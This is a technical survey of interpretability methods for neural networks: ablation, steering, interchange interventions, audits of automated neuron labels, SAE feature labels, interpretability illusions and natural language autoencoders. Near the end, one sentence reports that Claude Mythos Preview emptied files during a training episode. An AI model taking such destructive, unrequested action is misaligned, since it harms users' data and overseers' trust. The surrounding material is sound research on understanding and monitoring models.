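A network *encodes* a property if someone could tell from its activations whether the input has that property. It *uses* the property if changing those activations changes its output in the way we would expect from the property. For example, the network that reported the orientation of coloured bars encoded colour but hardly used it.

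Language models often carry unused information because each layer adds its results to the activations it receives, and what an early layer adds tends to remain there whether or not a later layer uses it. Huang and colleagues, who audited GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL, found that concepts can be spread widely across neurons. They trained probes to predict from a few neurons whether a text fitted a given label. The probe's F1 score (which combines precision and recall, and is 1 for a perfect probe) was 0.73 with 16 neurons whose labels had similar meanings and 0.69 with 16 neurons picked at random from a layer.

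Only an intervention can test whether a model relies on a particular handful of neurons. If almost any handful encodes a concept, finding the concept in one of them is weak evidence that the model relies on those neurons.

### Ablation and steering

Suppose that a feature has strength f on some input and direction d. An intervention replaces f with another strength f′ and lets the rest of the network run as usual. The activation h then becomes

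h′ = h + (f′ − f) d

In an *ablation*, f′ is zero. In *steering*, f′ is f plus a chosen amount, often a large one. In an *interchange intervention*, f′ is the feature's strength on a different input.

An ablation tests whether the model depends on the feature. If a feature labelled "years" does what its label says, ablating it should make the model worse at questions about dates without changing its answers about cooking. An unchanged score on dates counts against the label, though another part of the network may have compensated. An equal drop on both topics also counts against it, because either the feature does something more general or the ablation has damaged the model.

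When researchers edit an SAE feature, some of the loss in accuracy can come from the autoencoder. They often replace the model's activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which is never exact. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) therefore uses a run with the unedited reconstruction as its baseline. If a model answers 90% of date questions correctly on its own, 80% with the unedited reconstruction, and 78% with the "years" feature also removed, then removing the feature accounts for two points of the loss and the reconstruction accounts for the other ten.

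Steering tests what a feature can cause. If the label is right, adding more of the feature should move the output further towards the concept the label names. The label fails the test if the output moves towards something else, or if steering with a random feature has the same effect.

Steering results need to be compared with results for random features, because an apparent dose-dependent effect may not be specific to the features selected. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) steered SAE features while a model answered multiple-choice questions, adding one, two and then four standard deviations of a feature's activity, and measured how far this shifted the margin between the answers. The shift grew at every step for 51.8% of the 8,256 selected pairs of feature and question, compared with 46.6% for randomly chosen active features.

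A feature can pass one of these tests and fail another. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) counts a set of features as *sufficient* if activating it improves reasoning in a language with little training data. The set is *necessary* if suppressing it harms reasoning in a language with plenty of data, and *specific* if random features do not have the same effect. The model may not normally rely on a set of features even if it passes all three tests. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that an intervention can succeed without recovering the model's natural computation.

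### Swapping one year for another

An interchange intervention allows a more exact prediction. Huang and colleagues explain it with the prompt "The year after 2023 is". Suppose that a neuron has the label "years" and that the model always completes prompts of this kind correctly. The test then has three steps:

1. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation. The model answers 2001.
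2. Run the model on "The year after 2023 is" without changing anything. It answers 2024.
3. Run the second prompt again, but give the neuron the value it had in step 1.

If the neuron carries the year that the model uses, the answer in step 3 should be 2001, even though the prompt still contains 2023. If the model answers 2024, it must have taken the year from somewhere else, and the label fails for this task. Other answers can also be informative. For example, if the neuron carried only the last digit, the model would work from 2020 and answer 2021.

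In general, let b be the prompt that the model processes, s the prompt that supplies the value, and a(s) the neuron's activation on s. The label passes on this pair if

output(b, with a set to a(s)) = output(s)

The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the percentage of pairs for which this holds. A swap always inserts a value that the neuron takes on a similar prompt, whereas zero can be an unusual value for a neuron, and a steered value may be larger than any the neuron normally reaches.

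The label "years" is ambiguous, however. A neuron might be equally active on every year, indicating that a year is present but not which one. Its value would then be the same on both prompts, so the swap would change nothing and the neuron would fail the test, even though "years" is a fair label for it. Huang and colleagues partly allow for this by including words that are not years, such as "college". If the neuron indicates that a year is present, inserting its value from "The year after college is" should stop the model from answering 2024.

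### The 2023 audit of GPT-2 XL

Huang and colleagues first examined what the neurons encode. They drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 whose labels had a simulation score of at least 0.8, the top 0.6% of neurons in the model. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each label and wrote a sentence around each one. The researchers also collected passages from a large corpus on which the neuron was active, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the label fitted the active words. They checked the results by hand and found more than 95% of the sentences valid.

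Average precision was 0.64, so the neurons stayed inactive on about a third of the sentences that fitted their labels. Average recall was 0.50, so the labels fitted only half of the text on which the neurons were active. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also on a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Among these 300 neurons, those with higher simulation scores did not have better results (the correlation was −0.1), which is less surprising given how easily the label "2000 and 2001" could get a perfect score.

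Many labels were also too vague to test properly. More than 30% of all the GPT-4 labels contained the phrase "related to". If a neuron labelled "mentions of pizza and related food items" is inactive on "mozzarella", it is hard to say whether the label is wrong.

The interventions used a separate set of about 80,000 neurons, 27% of the total, whose labels concerned numbers, verbs, times or locations. Huang and colleagues used two tasks that GPT-2 XL could do for each concept, because neurons with the same label may have different roles. One neuron might detect a number in the first layer, while another compares two numbers in a middle layer. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, writing "played" after a sentence about people who play the piano every day, and naming the capital of a country.

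They did not expect a single neuron to carry a whole concept, so they ranked the neurons in a layer, took the top K%, and swapped all of these at once. They tried values of K from 1 to 100 and compared three ways of ranking:

- by how confidently GPT-4's labels matched the concept;
- at random;
- by correlation, which favoured neurons that were active on the target words in the test prompts and inactive on the other words.

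On most tasks, neurons chosen by label did no better than random ones. For example, someone who wanted to edit what the model knows about capitals would have done no better with neurons labelled "locations" than with neurons picked at random. Numbers were the only exception, and even there neurons chosen by label did far worse than neurons chosen by correlation.

The success of the correlation ranking shows that the test could detect an effect and that the layers contained neurons that carried the concepts. So the labels' failure can't be explained by an insensitive test or a lack of such neurons. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest correlation accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer, but the labels had not identified these neurons.

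It also means that observing activations can help to find the neurons a model uses, though it can't confirm that the model uses them. The choice of text matters. The correlation ranking had an advantage because it used the same prompts as the test, whereas GPT-4 had written its labels from a handful of unrelated passages. A neuron labelled "locations" because it responds to Shanghai may be inactive on "Canada". The comparison is therefore somewhat unfair to GPT-4 as a labeller, but it still fairly tests whether people can use the labels to find the right neurons.

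The result concerns large groups of neurons, since 20% of a layer in GPT-2 XL is 1,280 of its 6,400 neurons. Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping one neuron was enough to change the model's behaviour. In the middle and later layers, even swapping a whole layer had no effect unless they swapped several consecutive layers together. They concluded that individual neurons are probably not the best unit of analysis.

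That conclusion looks less secure now. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features for tracing a model's computations. Labels have improved too. Tigges and colleagues found that their descriptions are most precise when a neuron's activity is in the top or bottom 3% of its range, which is when neurons exert most of their influence. The 2023 audit is best read as an assessment of one early set of labels, which GPT-4 wrote without running any experiments.

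### Labels made from a feature's effects

A label made only from passages that activate a feature would describe what the feature does only by coincidence. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) therefore made labels from features' effects on the model's output. They used two methods and compared both with labels made from activating passages.

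*Vocabulary projection* doesn't require running the model on any text. At its last step, a language model multiplies its final activation by a matrix W to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The method treats the feature's direction d as if it were that final activation:

scores = W · LayerNorm(d)

LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model applies just before this step. GPT-4o mini writes a label based on the 50 highest-scoring tokens and the 50 lowest-scoring ones. The method ignores what the layers in between might do to the feature's contribution, and it works less well for features in early layers.

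The other method, *token change*, is an intervention. The researchers run the model on 32 short random passages, then run it again with the feature fixed at a high value. GPT-4o mini writes a label from the tokens whose scores changed the most.

The researchers test each label in two ways. In the input test, a language model reads the label and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passes if the feature's average activity is higher on the first five. In the output test, the researchers steer the model with the feature while it continues open-ended prompts such as "I think", then repeat this with two random features. A judge model reads the label and the three sets of text and picks the set that fits best. The label passes if the judge picks the text produced with the labelled feature. Guessing would pass a third of the time.

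The percentages of labels that passed include these:

| Label made from | Input test, neurons in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct | Output test, SAE features in Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Activating passages | 85.6 | 49.2 |
| Vocabulary projection | 71.2 | 56.5 |
| Token change | 74.0 | 54.9 |

Labels based on activating passages predicted inputs better, and labels based on effects predicted steered text better. The columns come from different models, so they shouldn't be compared. A neuron nearly always has some activity, so an unrelated label would pass the input test about half the time. But if an SAE feature's label is wrong, the feature is usually at zero on all ten sentences and the label fails. This probably explains why labels based on activating passages passed the input test for only about 57% of the Gemma-2 features.

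Combining both kinds of evidence improved scores on both tests. When the labelling model was given activating passages together with the results of either output method, the input score for the Gemma-2 features rose from about 57% to 67%. The combinations beat the best single method for Gemma-2 by six to ten points on each test. For the Llama neurons, the gain on the input test was much smaller, from 85.6% to about 87%. An elaborate procedure that generated several labels from activating passages and kept the one with the best simulation score did better on that test, at 89.8%.

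One of their examples shows why it helps to combine evidence about what activates a feature with evidence about how it affects the output. The feature is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, so a label based on those sentences would be something like "business competition". In the output, however, it promotes words about war. Both descriptions are accurate, but someone who had only one of them would misunderstand the feature. Together they suggest that it helps the model produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

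Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the input and output labels of 100 SAE features by hand, using only labels that had passed both tests. Although both labels were accurate, they were similar for only 41% of the features. For 23%, they described different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23%, the output label was a more general version of the input label. For the remaining 13%, the labels had no clear relation.

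Output labels can sometimes help find text that activates a feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the output methods to generate 1,600 prompts for each of 1,850 "dead" SAE features, which no known text had activated. They found at least one activating prompt for 62% of the features from the model's main stream of activations, but for only 9% of those from the feed-forward layers. In most of the successful cases, a prompt with one ordinary token was enough. With so many attempts per feature, some successes may have had little to do with the label, but a feature's effects evidently give some clue to what activates it.

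The tests are fairly coarse. The input test requires only a difference in averages, so it can't distinguish a trigger from a close correlate. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the output test as noisy, and they did not separate words a feature promotes from words it suppresses. Their output methods also depend on the model's vocabulary, so they are unsuitable for features that track something hard to put into a word, such as a token's position in the text.

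### Features that detect a concept and features that produce it

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) propose that many features are either *input features*, which mainly capture patterns in the text the model reads, or *output features*, which mainly influence the words it writes. They score each feature on both roles, using the top 20 tokens in its vocabulary projection.

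The *input score* is the fraction of the feature's most activating tokens that are among these 20. For the *output score*, the researchers run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and strongly amplify the feature. They take the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens among the model's predictions for the next word, and compute

P = (1 − r/V) · p

where r is the token's rank, V is the size of the vocabulary and p is the token's probability. The output score is P with the feature amplified minus P without it. For a token at the top of the ranking, r/V is close to zero, so an output score of 0.8 means that amplifying the feature raised the chance of the word by about 80 percentage points.

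In Gemma-2 2B, a feature in layer 8 has an input score of 0.82 for "primary" and an output score of almost zero. Arad and colleagues found that steering with it gently had no effect, while steering hard made the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 for "hair" and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at the right strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair in a crowd.

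Input and output scores were measured for 100 random features from every layer of two Gemma-2 models. In the first half of the layers, input scores were mostly high and output scores were close to zero. The pattern was reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers in between. Few features scored highly on both, and steering with those that did often had odd effects. For example, steering with a feature whose top token was "contact" made the model write about "lenses".

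This separation arises partly because both scores use the same list of tokens. A feature can only score highly on both if it responds to a word and then promotes the same word or a closely related one. Text seldom repeats a word immediately, so such a feature would do little to help a well-trained model predict the next word. The "hair" feature has an input score of 0, but it must still be active on something, presumably text after which "hair" is a likely next word.

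The "primary" feature also shows that a failed steering test can be misread. The feature didn't make the model write "primary", which would refute the label if it were meant to describe the feature's output. But the model continued the text as though it had just read the word, as one would expect if the feature detects it. The same label can therefore predict different steering results, depending on whether it describes what the feature responds to or what it promotes.

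The distinction is useful to people who want to control a model. SAE features had performed rather poorly on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. Arad and colleagues removed features with output scores below 0.1 and reported a two- to threefold improvement.

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
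| SAE features with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The claimed improvement compares the filtered features with the figures that AxBench reported. The paper's own rerun without the filter already scored much higher than those figures. Compared with that rerun, the filter raised the score by about 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31. Asking the model for the concept worked about twice as well as steering with the best features. The passages that activate a feature turned out to be a poor guide to whether it is good for steering.

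### One neuron and two Johns

The "John" neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which contributes the name for both a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel, is easier to understand from what it adds to the model's activations. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on and off. Each neuron has one fixed vector w, and on every token it adds

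a · w

to the model's running activations, where a is the neuron's activation on that token. The context determines a, but the direction of w never changes.

For the "John" neuron, the sign of a matters too. Each neuron in this model has a gate that controls whether it contributes, and this neuron's gate is open only when a is negative. In practice, the neuron therefore adds −w, which promotes "John". Someone who read only the top of the vocabulary projection of w would miss this, because the tokens that −w promotes are at the bottom.

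Neurons that mix unrelated concepts in what they contribute seem to be rare. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two such concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. But they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, so the label "John" describes only one contribution to the answer.

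A label made from activating passages can describe what triggers a feature, provided that someone has separated the trigger from its correlates, but it leaves out what the feature does. The automated label for the "John" neuron has this gap. The label "promotes 'John'" would describe the neuron's immediate effect but not the contexts in which the neuron has it. An auditor who wanted to know why the name had appeared in a particular answer would need both kinds of label.

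Even a combined label describes only a feature's direct effect on the next word. The "primary" feature acts through later layers, which require information about which word came before, and its vocabulary projection doesn't show how they use that information. An interchange intervention on a suitable task can test this, but a researcher must first think of the task, and the result applies only to that task.

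Knowing a neuron's trigger and its immediate effect is enough for some purposes. Neurons that Shone and Dunlap selected by both generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. These neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did.

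## What intervention tests leave undecided

An intervention shows how a network behaves after someone has changed it, but researchers usually want to know how it behaves when nobody interferes. The inference from the first to the second can fail in several ways. For example, other parts of the network may take over from a removed feature, or the edit may create activations that no real input would produce.

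### Features with a backup

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a network that copies a yes-or-no input into two units, A and B, and answers "yes" if either is on. Silencing either unit alone changes nothing because the other still supplies the answer, so someone who silenced one unit at a time would conclude that the network uses neither. Silencing both makes the network always answer "no", which shows that this conclusion is wrong.

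Both units in this example are active all along. In real language models, some components do little until a researcher removes another one, and then they take over part of its work.

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, examined how much labelled features matter in GPT-2 small. Each prompt named two people who had gone somewhere together, then repeated one name as the giver of an object and stopped just before the recipient. The correct continuation was the other person's name. Munigety trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 features on one layer. For each of 16 names, at least one feature was strongly active when the name was the answer and nearly inactive when it was the repeated name.

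The right name scored about 3.7 higher than the other name on average. Removing one of these features reduced this gap by 0.67 on average when its name was the answer, and had almost no effect on other prompts. Removing 15 of them together reduced the overall average gap to 3.33, and the right name still scored higher in 98.4% of cases.

Munigety concludes that the model has redundant routes to the answer. This is plausible, but the 98.4% figure is weaker evidence for it than it looks. Each feature matters for one name, so removing 15 features removes only about one that is relevant to a given prompt. Lowering a preference of 3.7 by 0.67 would rarely change the answer, even if the model had no other route to it.

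Removing several features that support the *same* answer would be a better test for backups. It also helps to insert activity. In the two-unit network, switching A on when the input is "no" changes the answer to "yes", which reveals an influence that removal misses.

The study also compared ten features' effects with their selectivity, which is a feature's average activity when its name was the answer divided by its average activity when its name was the repeated one. The more selective features tended to have smaller effects (r = −0.56). The "Sid" feature had a ratio of 321 and an effect of 0.34, while the "Jane" feature had a ratio of 19 and an effect of 1.16. But with only ten features, a correlation this strong would arise by chance about 9% of the time. It also depends on three features with ratios of 80 or more, and among the other seven the correlation is about +0.5. A very high ratio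 mostly means that the feature was close to zero when its name was the repeated one. The result is a good reason not to rank features by selectivity, but it doesn't show that selective features generally matter less.

Rewording the prompts ("it was John who handed…") left the features almost as active as before, but the average drop from removing one was 0.42, compared with 0.89 for the original wording in the same experiment. A feature can therefore still detect a name well while having less influence on the answer. These results come from one task and one small autoencoder, so the numbers may not hold for larger models.

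### Steering through a correlate

Ablation can make a feature look less important than it is, and steering can make a feature look more important than it is. Suppose a feature makes a reasoning model more likely to write "wait". When someone amplifies the feature, the model writes "wait" and then checks its last step, because checking usually follows that word in its training text. The response gets longer and may end with a better answer. Labeling the feature "reasoning" would be misleading, because its direct effect was to promote one word, and the model checked its work in response to that word.

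To separate these effects, a researcher could amplify the feature while preventing the model from writing "wait". If the model still goes back over its work, the feature does more than promote that word, though it could be promoting similar ones such as "hmm". The researcher could also insert "wait" without amplifying the feature. If this lengthens the response just as much, the steering result is no evidence that the feature does more than promote the word. Fang and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they compared steering the feature with promoting typical words, and steering worked better.

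Lamsiyah and colleagues review a benchmark for making Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language. A direction computed from the difference between average activations scored 84.5, while the corresponding method with SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the autoencoder. Still, a difference between averages includes everything that tends to differ between the two sets of text used to compute it, and those extra differences may help with steering. Good control over the output is therefore weak evidence that a direction isolates the concept in its label.

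### Edits that open an unused path

An edit can combine normal values into an abnormal activation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains this geometrically. Suppose a network's activations always lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the origin.

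Grant and colleagues found that several common interventions moved activations away from their natural distribution, as did replacing them with an autoencoder's reconstructions. This shift is often harmless because later layers ignore some directions. It becomes a problem if the unusual activation triggers a path that the network doesn't use on real inputs.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a tiny network in which this happens. It turns an input x into three hidden values and then into an output y:

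h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The first hidden value, h₁, carries the input but does not affect the output. The second, h₂, could change the output, but it is always zero. Only the third, h₃, carries the input to the output. If we run the network on x = 1 but swap in the value from x = 5 along the diagonal direction between h₁ and h₂, the hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. Swapping h₃ instead would give the same output. The diagonal swap produces this output by using variation in h₁ to change h₂, a connection that the original network doesn't have.

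They then found a similar case in GPT-2 small, using the same kind of sentence about two names. They used distributed alignment search to train a direction so that swapping activations along it would make the model treat the names as if they had appeared in the other order. The percentages below show how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. A value above 100% means the average preference reversed.

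| What they swapped | Feed-forward layer | Main stream of activations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations | −8% | 123.6% |

The "disconnected part" of a direction is the part that the relevant later computation can't read. In the main stream, removing this part made little difference, and swapping the whole stream worked about as well as swapping only the direction. In the feed-forward layer, most of the effect depended on the disconnected part, and swapping the whole layer slightly strengthened the original answer. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing that layer's weights with random numbers.

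Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They apply the same check to h₃, the direction the tiny network uses to compute its output. Removing the disconnected part of h₃ changes the result of the swap from 5 to 1.8, so the check would reject the right answer. But Makelov and colleagues define swaps for directions of length 1, and rescaling the shortened direction to that length brings the output back to 5. The same is true of the misleading diagonal, so the check can't distinguish the two directions in this network either way.

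Wu and colleagues also point out that the direction in the feed-forward layer changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they would count as a null result. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually contribute to an answer, so a few shifts of this size could together change it. Wu and colleagues are more persuasive about a second experiment, on factual knowledge, which trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Such training may only have found a direction that produces the other answer.

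The reply weakens the check based on disconnected parts, but it does less to explain why swapping the whole feed-forward layer failed. That swap involves no training and no splitting of directions. The layer may carry the names' order in two parts whose effects normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues considered this and thought it unlikely in as many layers as their results would require.

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) propose comparing the effect of every trained direction with the effect of swapping the whole state. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of the state add up to the effect of the whole. If one direction moves the output by 3 and the whole state moves it by 1, the remaining parts must move it back by 2. In one example, a trained direction moved Qwen2.5-0.5B's judgement of a film review three times as far as swapping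 its entire final state did. The direction had been trained to produce larger effects, and most of the excess disappeared when they trained it to match the whole state's effect instead. A direction is therefore not a better account of what the model does just because its effect is larger.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted unused paths in four language models to find out whether any test can detect them. The paths stayed inactive on all the normal prompts, so switching them off showed which successful interventions had relied on them. On a task about pronouns, common measures of how far the edited activation lay from normal ones did worse than guessing, scoring 0.21 to 0.46, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Another test keeps each later neuron within the range it has when the model normally gives that answer, and measures how much of the preference for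 the answer disappears. It scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted path pushed individual neurons out of range, but only 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models when every neuron stayed within its range.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% on one task when the search deliberately avoided the most natural directions. So the problem seems rare in the models' ordinary directions, but Liu and Chen can't rule out that it also occurs along paths that keep every neuron within its normal range.

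### What the autoencoder fails to rebuild

An autoencoder's reconstruction x̂ differs from the real activation h by an error e = h − x̂. A researcher who replaces h with an edited reconstruction also deletes e. A baseline run with the unedited reconstruction allows for this loss. The alternative, which Lamsiyah and colleagues describe, is to add the error back:

h′ = x̂′ + e = h + (x̂′ − x̂)

Here x̂′ is the reconstruction after the edit. Without an edit, h′ equals h exactly, so any change in the output must come from the edit.

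Removing an autoencoder feature while keeping the reconstruction error may leave part of the concept in place, because the error may contain some of it. Suppose an activation represents a year with a total strength of 5, of which the "years" feature captures 4 and the error contains 1. Removing only the feature leaves some of the year, perhaps enough for a correct answer. Deleting the error as well removes the rest of the year, along with everything else the autoencoder missed.

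Even if removing a feature changes nothing, the model may still be using the concept, because other features can also represent it. A specialised feature sometimes covers some of the cases a broader one would, so a "years" feature might not activate on "1945" because a "Second World War" feature does. Munigety's autoencoder reconstructed 99.7% of the variance in the activations, but the 15 features labelled as concerning names accounted for only 31%. Nobody had checked whether the rest also concerned names.

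### Explanations of random networks

The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 demonstration in which a standard brain-imaging analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. Like Heap and colleagues' study of autoencoder labels, the paper compares results from trained networks with results from random networks, which have learned nothing and so can serve the same purpose as the fish.

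One of its experiments trained linear probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using BERT's activations. Every layer did much better than guessing. But when the researchers repeated the procedure on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, no layer of the trained model was statistically distinguishable from the copies. The p-value for this comparison is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

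If four of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 5/101, or about 0.05. In a similar test on parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the random copies. The other layers may still have the information, since much of it is already present in the words themselves and even random layers pass it on.

Comparison with a randomised network is useful for both probes and interventions. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction that changed the output even when the feed-forward layer had random weights, which shows that a trained direction can do this without the layer having learned anything relevant. Anyone who searches for such directions should run the same search on a randomised network. They can randomise all the weights to test whether training matters at all, or one layer to test whether that layer's learned weights matter.

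### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Even the results of a well-controlled test can fit more than one explanation. The network with units A and B has three possible explanations: it uses only A, only B, or both. A common way to test an explanation is to keep the units it includes, silence the rest and see whether the output stays the same. All three explanations pass. Preferring the simplest explanation makes matters worse here, because it rules out "both", which is correct, and gives no reason to choose between the other two.

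A researcher can settle this with a different intervention. When the input is "no", switching A on makes the network answer "yes", which rules out "only B". Switching B on rules out "only A" in the same way.

Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the available evidence could in principle single out one value for it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating explanations as estimates of this kind. Researchers would specify which questions an explanation must answer, which explanations they will consider, and how they measure mistakes. An explanation e then has an average error

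L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's prediction for q)

where D measures how far the prediction is from the network's answer. If several explanations have the lowest error, researchers should report them all instead of picking one. They should also give the uncertainty that comes from testing a limited number of questions, and compare the result with stated alternatives such as a random network.

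The questions used to test a label can be inputs. For example, editing the ground in the photographs of wolves and dogs adds inputs that fit only one of the labels "wolf" and "snow".

The proposal doesn't stop anyone from choosing questions that suit a favourite explanation, but it requires them to disclose the choice. A harder problem is that nobody knows beforehand which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations in a large network. Agreement between methods is not a substitute for intervention tests. In a test on GPT-2 small, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* found that three ways of estimating features' importance agreed fairly well with each other (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) but poorly with the measured effects of changing those features.

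*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the related point that the autoencoder features people can interpret need not be the only ones that would fit the activations. It also warns that researchers often use correlations or average effects to draw conclusions about what would have happened in a particular case. Claude Mythos Preview emptied files during a training episode, and an average effect across other prompts wouldn't show whether it would still have done so without the activity labelled "guilt and shame". Rerunning that episode with the feature silenced would come closer, if researchers also checked for backup mechanisms and side effects.

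### Tests for a trigger and tests for a role

Supporting a claim about what triggers a feature mainly requires changing the input. The label should predict the feature's activity on new examples, including difficult ones that contain the likely correlates but lack the named property. Researchers should then vary the property and its correlates separately, holding one fixed while changing the other. For the snow unit, this means replacing the ground under the same wolf and replacing the wolf on the same ground. Researchers should test rival labels in the same way. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the controls depend on the claim, since a feature for a grammatical pattern should stay active when the words change, but a feature for a particular word need not.

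To test a claim about a feature's role, researchers need to change the feature inside the network and predict which outputs will change. Swapping in a value from another real input is usually better than choosing an extreme one, and an edit made through an autoencoder should add the reconstruction error back. Researchers can compare the result with the effects of random edits of the same size and of swapping the whole layer. They should also check that the outputs they expect to stay the same do so, and repeat the test with reworded prompts. If ablating the feature has no effect, they still need to ablate it together with its likely backups before concluding that it has no role.

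These tests can show what triggers a feature and, separately, how the feature affects the output, without showing that the feature connects the two in a given case. To test the connection, researchers can change the trigger while holding the feature at its old value. Suppose adding snow to a photograph raises the score for "wolf". If the score stays the same when the snow unit is held at its earlier value, the snow affects the score through that unit. If the score still rises by half as much, about half of the effect reaches the output by another route, and the label "snow detector" for this unit explains only part of the answer.

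## Free-text descriptions of a model's activations

A verbalizer's free text describes a model's state at a single token, whereas a feature's label has to fit many inputs. The text can mention several things, such as who the user seems to be and which word the model is about to write. To give the reason for an output, the text has to be right about what triggered the state and what role the state played in producing the output.

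### Asking questions about an activation

Most verbalizers receive an activation at a placeholder token in a prompt, then continue the prompt as though the activation were part of the preceding text. Some methods, such as Patchscopes, use an ordinary language model without further training. Others need training. *Activation oracles*, for instance, extend LatentQA's approach of learning from questions and answers. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) lists their training tasks: answering questions about a hidden system prompt, answering yes-or-no classification questions, and predicting nearby tokens.

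This kind of training needs correct answers, so it can only cover facts that researchers can establish some other way. The question can also influence the answer. If someone asks an oracle whether a model took its user for a Russian speaker, the oracle can guess "yes" from the question alone. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simply rewording a question shifted scores by up to 10%. One oracle, asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, invented an unrelated story about memorable brand names.

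### From numbers to text and back

A *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA, does without questions. Its training repeats a round trip:

1. Run the model under study on a text, record its activation h on one token at a chosen layer, and rescale h to length 1.
2. Give h to the verbalizer, which is a copy of the same model. It writes a description z, usually four or five short passages.
3. Give z to a *reconstructor*, another copy of the model that stops at the chosen layer. A learned linear map turns its activation on the last token into an estimate ĥ.
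4. Adjust both copies so that ĥ comes closer to h.

The quantity to reduce is the squared error, averaged over many activations and descriptions:

L = E ‖h − ĥ‖²

Training the reconstructor is ordinary regression, with the text as input and the activation as the target. The verbalizer is harder to train because its output is discrete words, so the error can't be backpropagated through the text to its weights. It is trained by reinforcement learning instead. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation. Descriptions that lead to lower error get higher rewards, and training makes those descriptions more likely.

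Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the results as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. A system that always returned the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. If returning the average gives an error of 0.50 and the descriptions reduce it to 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. The NLAs in the study reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

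This process can't start from two untrained copies of the model, because the verbalizer has never received an activation in place of a token and writes nonsense. The researchers began with supervised training. They cut passages off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point to predict the next words. The verbalizer learned to produce Claude's answers from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse. This alone gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. In early runs without this step, the text sometimes became garbled even as the FVE rose.

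During reinforcement learning, a penalty also keeps the text readable. The penalty grows as the verbalizer's word probabilities move away from those it had after the initial supervised training. The readable style therefore comes largely from Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that these guesses introduce unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

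### Editing "rabbit" to "mouse"

The descriptions clearly carry some information about the activations. The researchers paraphrased them, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly each time, so the two copies are not relying on a code hidden in the exact wording. On five tests where the researchers could anticipate what an activation should contain, scores rose along with the FVE, although one rose only from 83% to 86%. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural language autoencoders*, presents the rise in scores as more important than the better reconstruction. The researchers point out that a language model that only read the original text would probably also do well on these tests.

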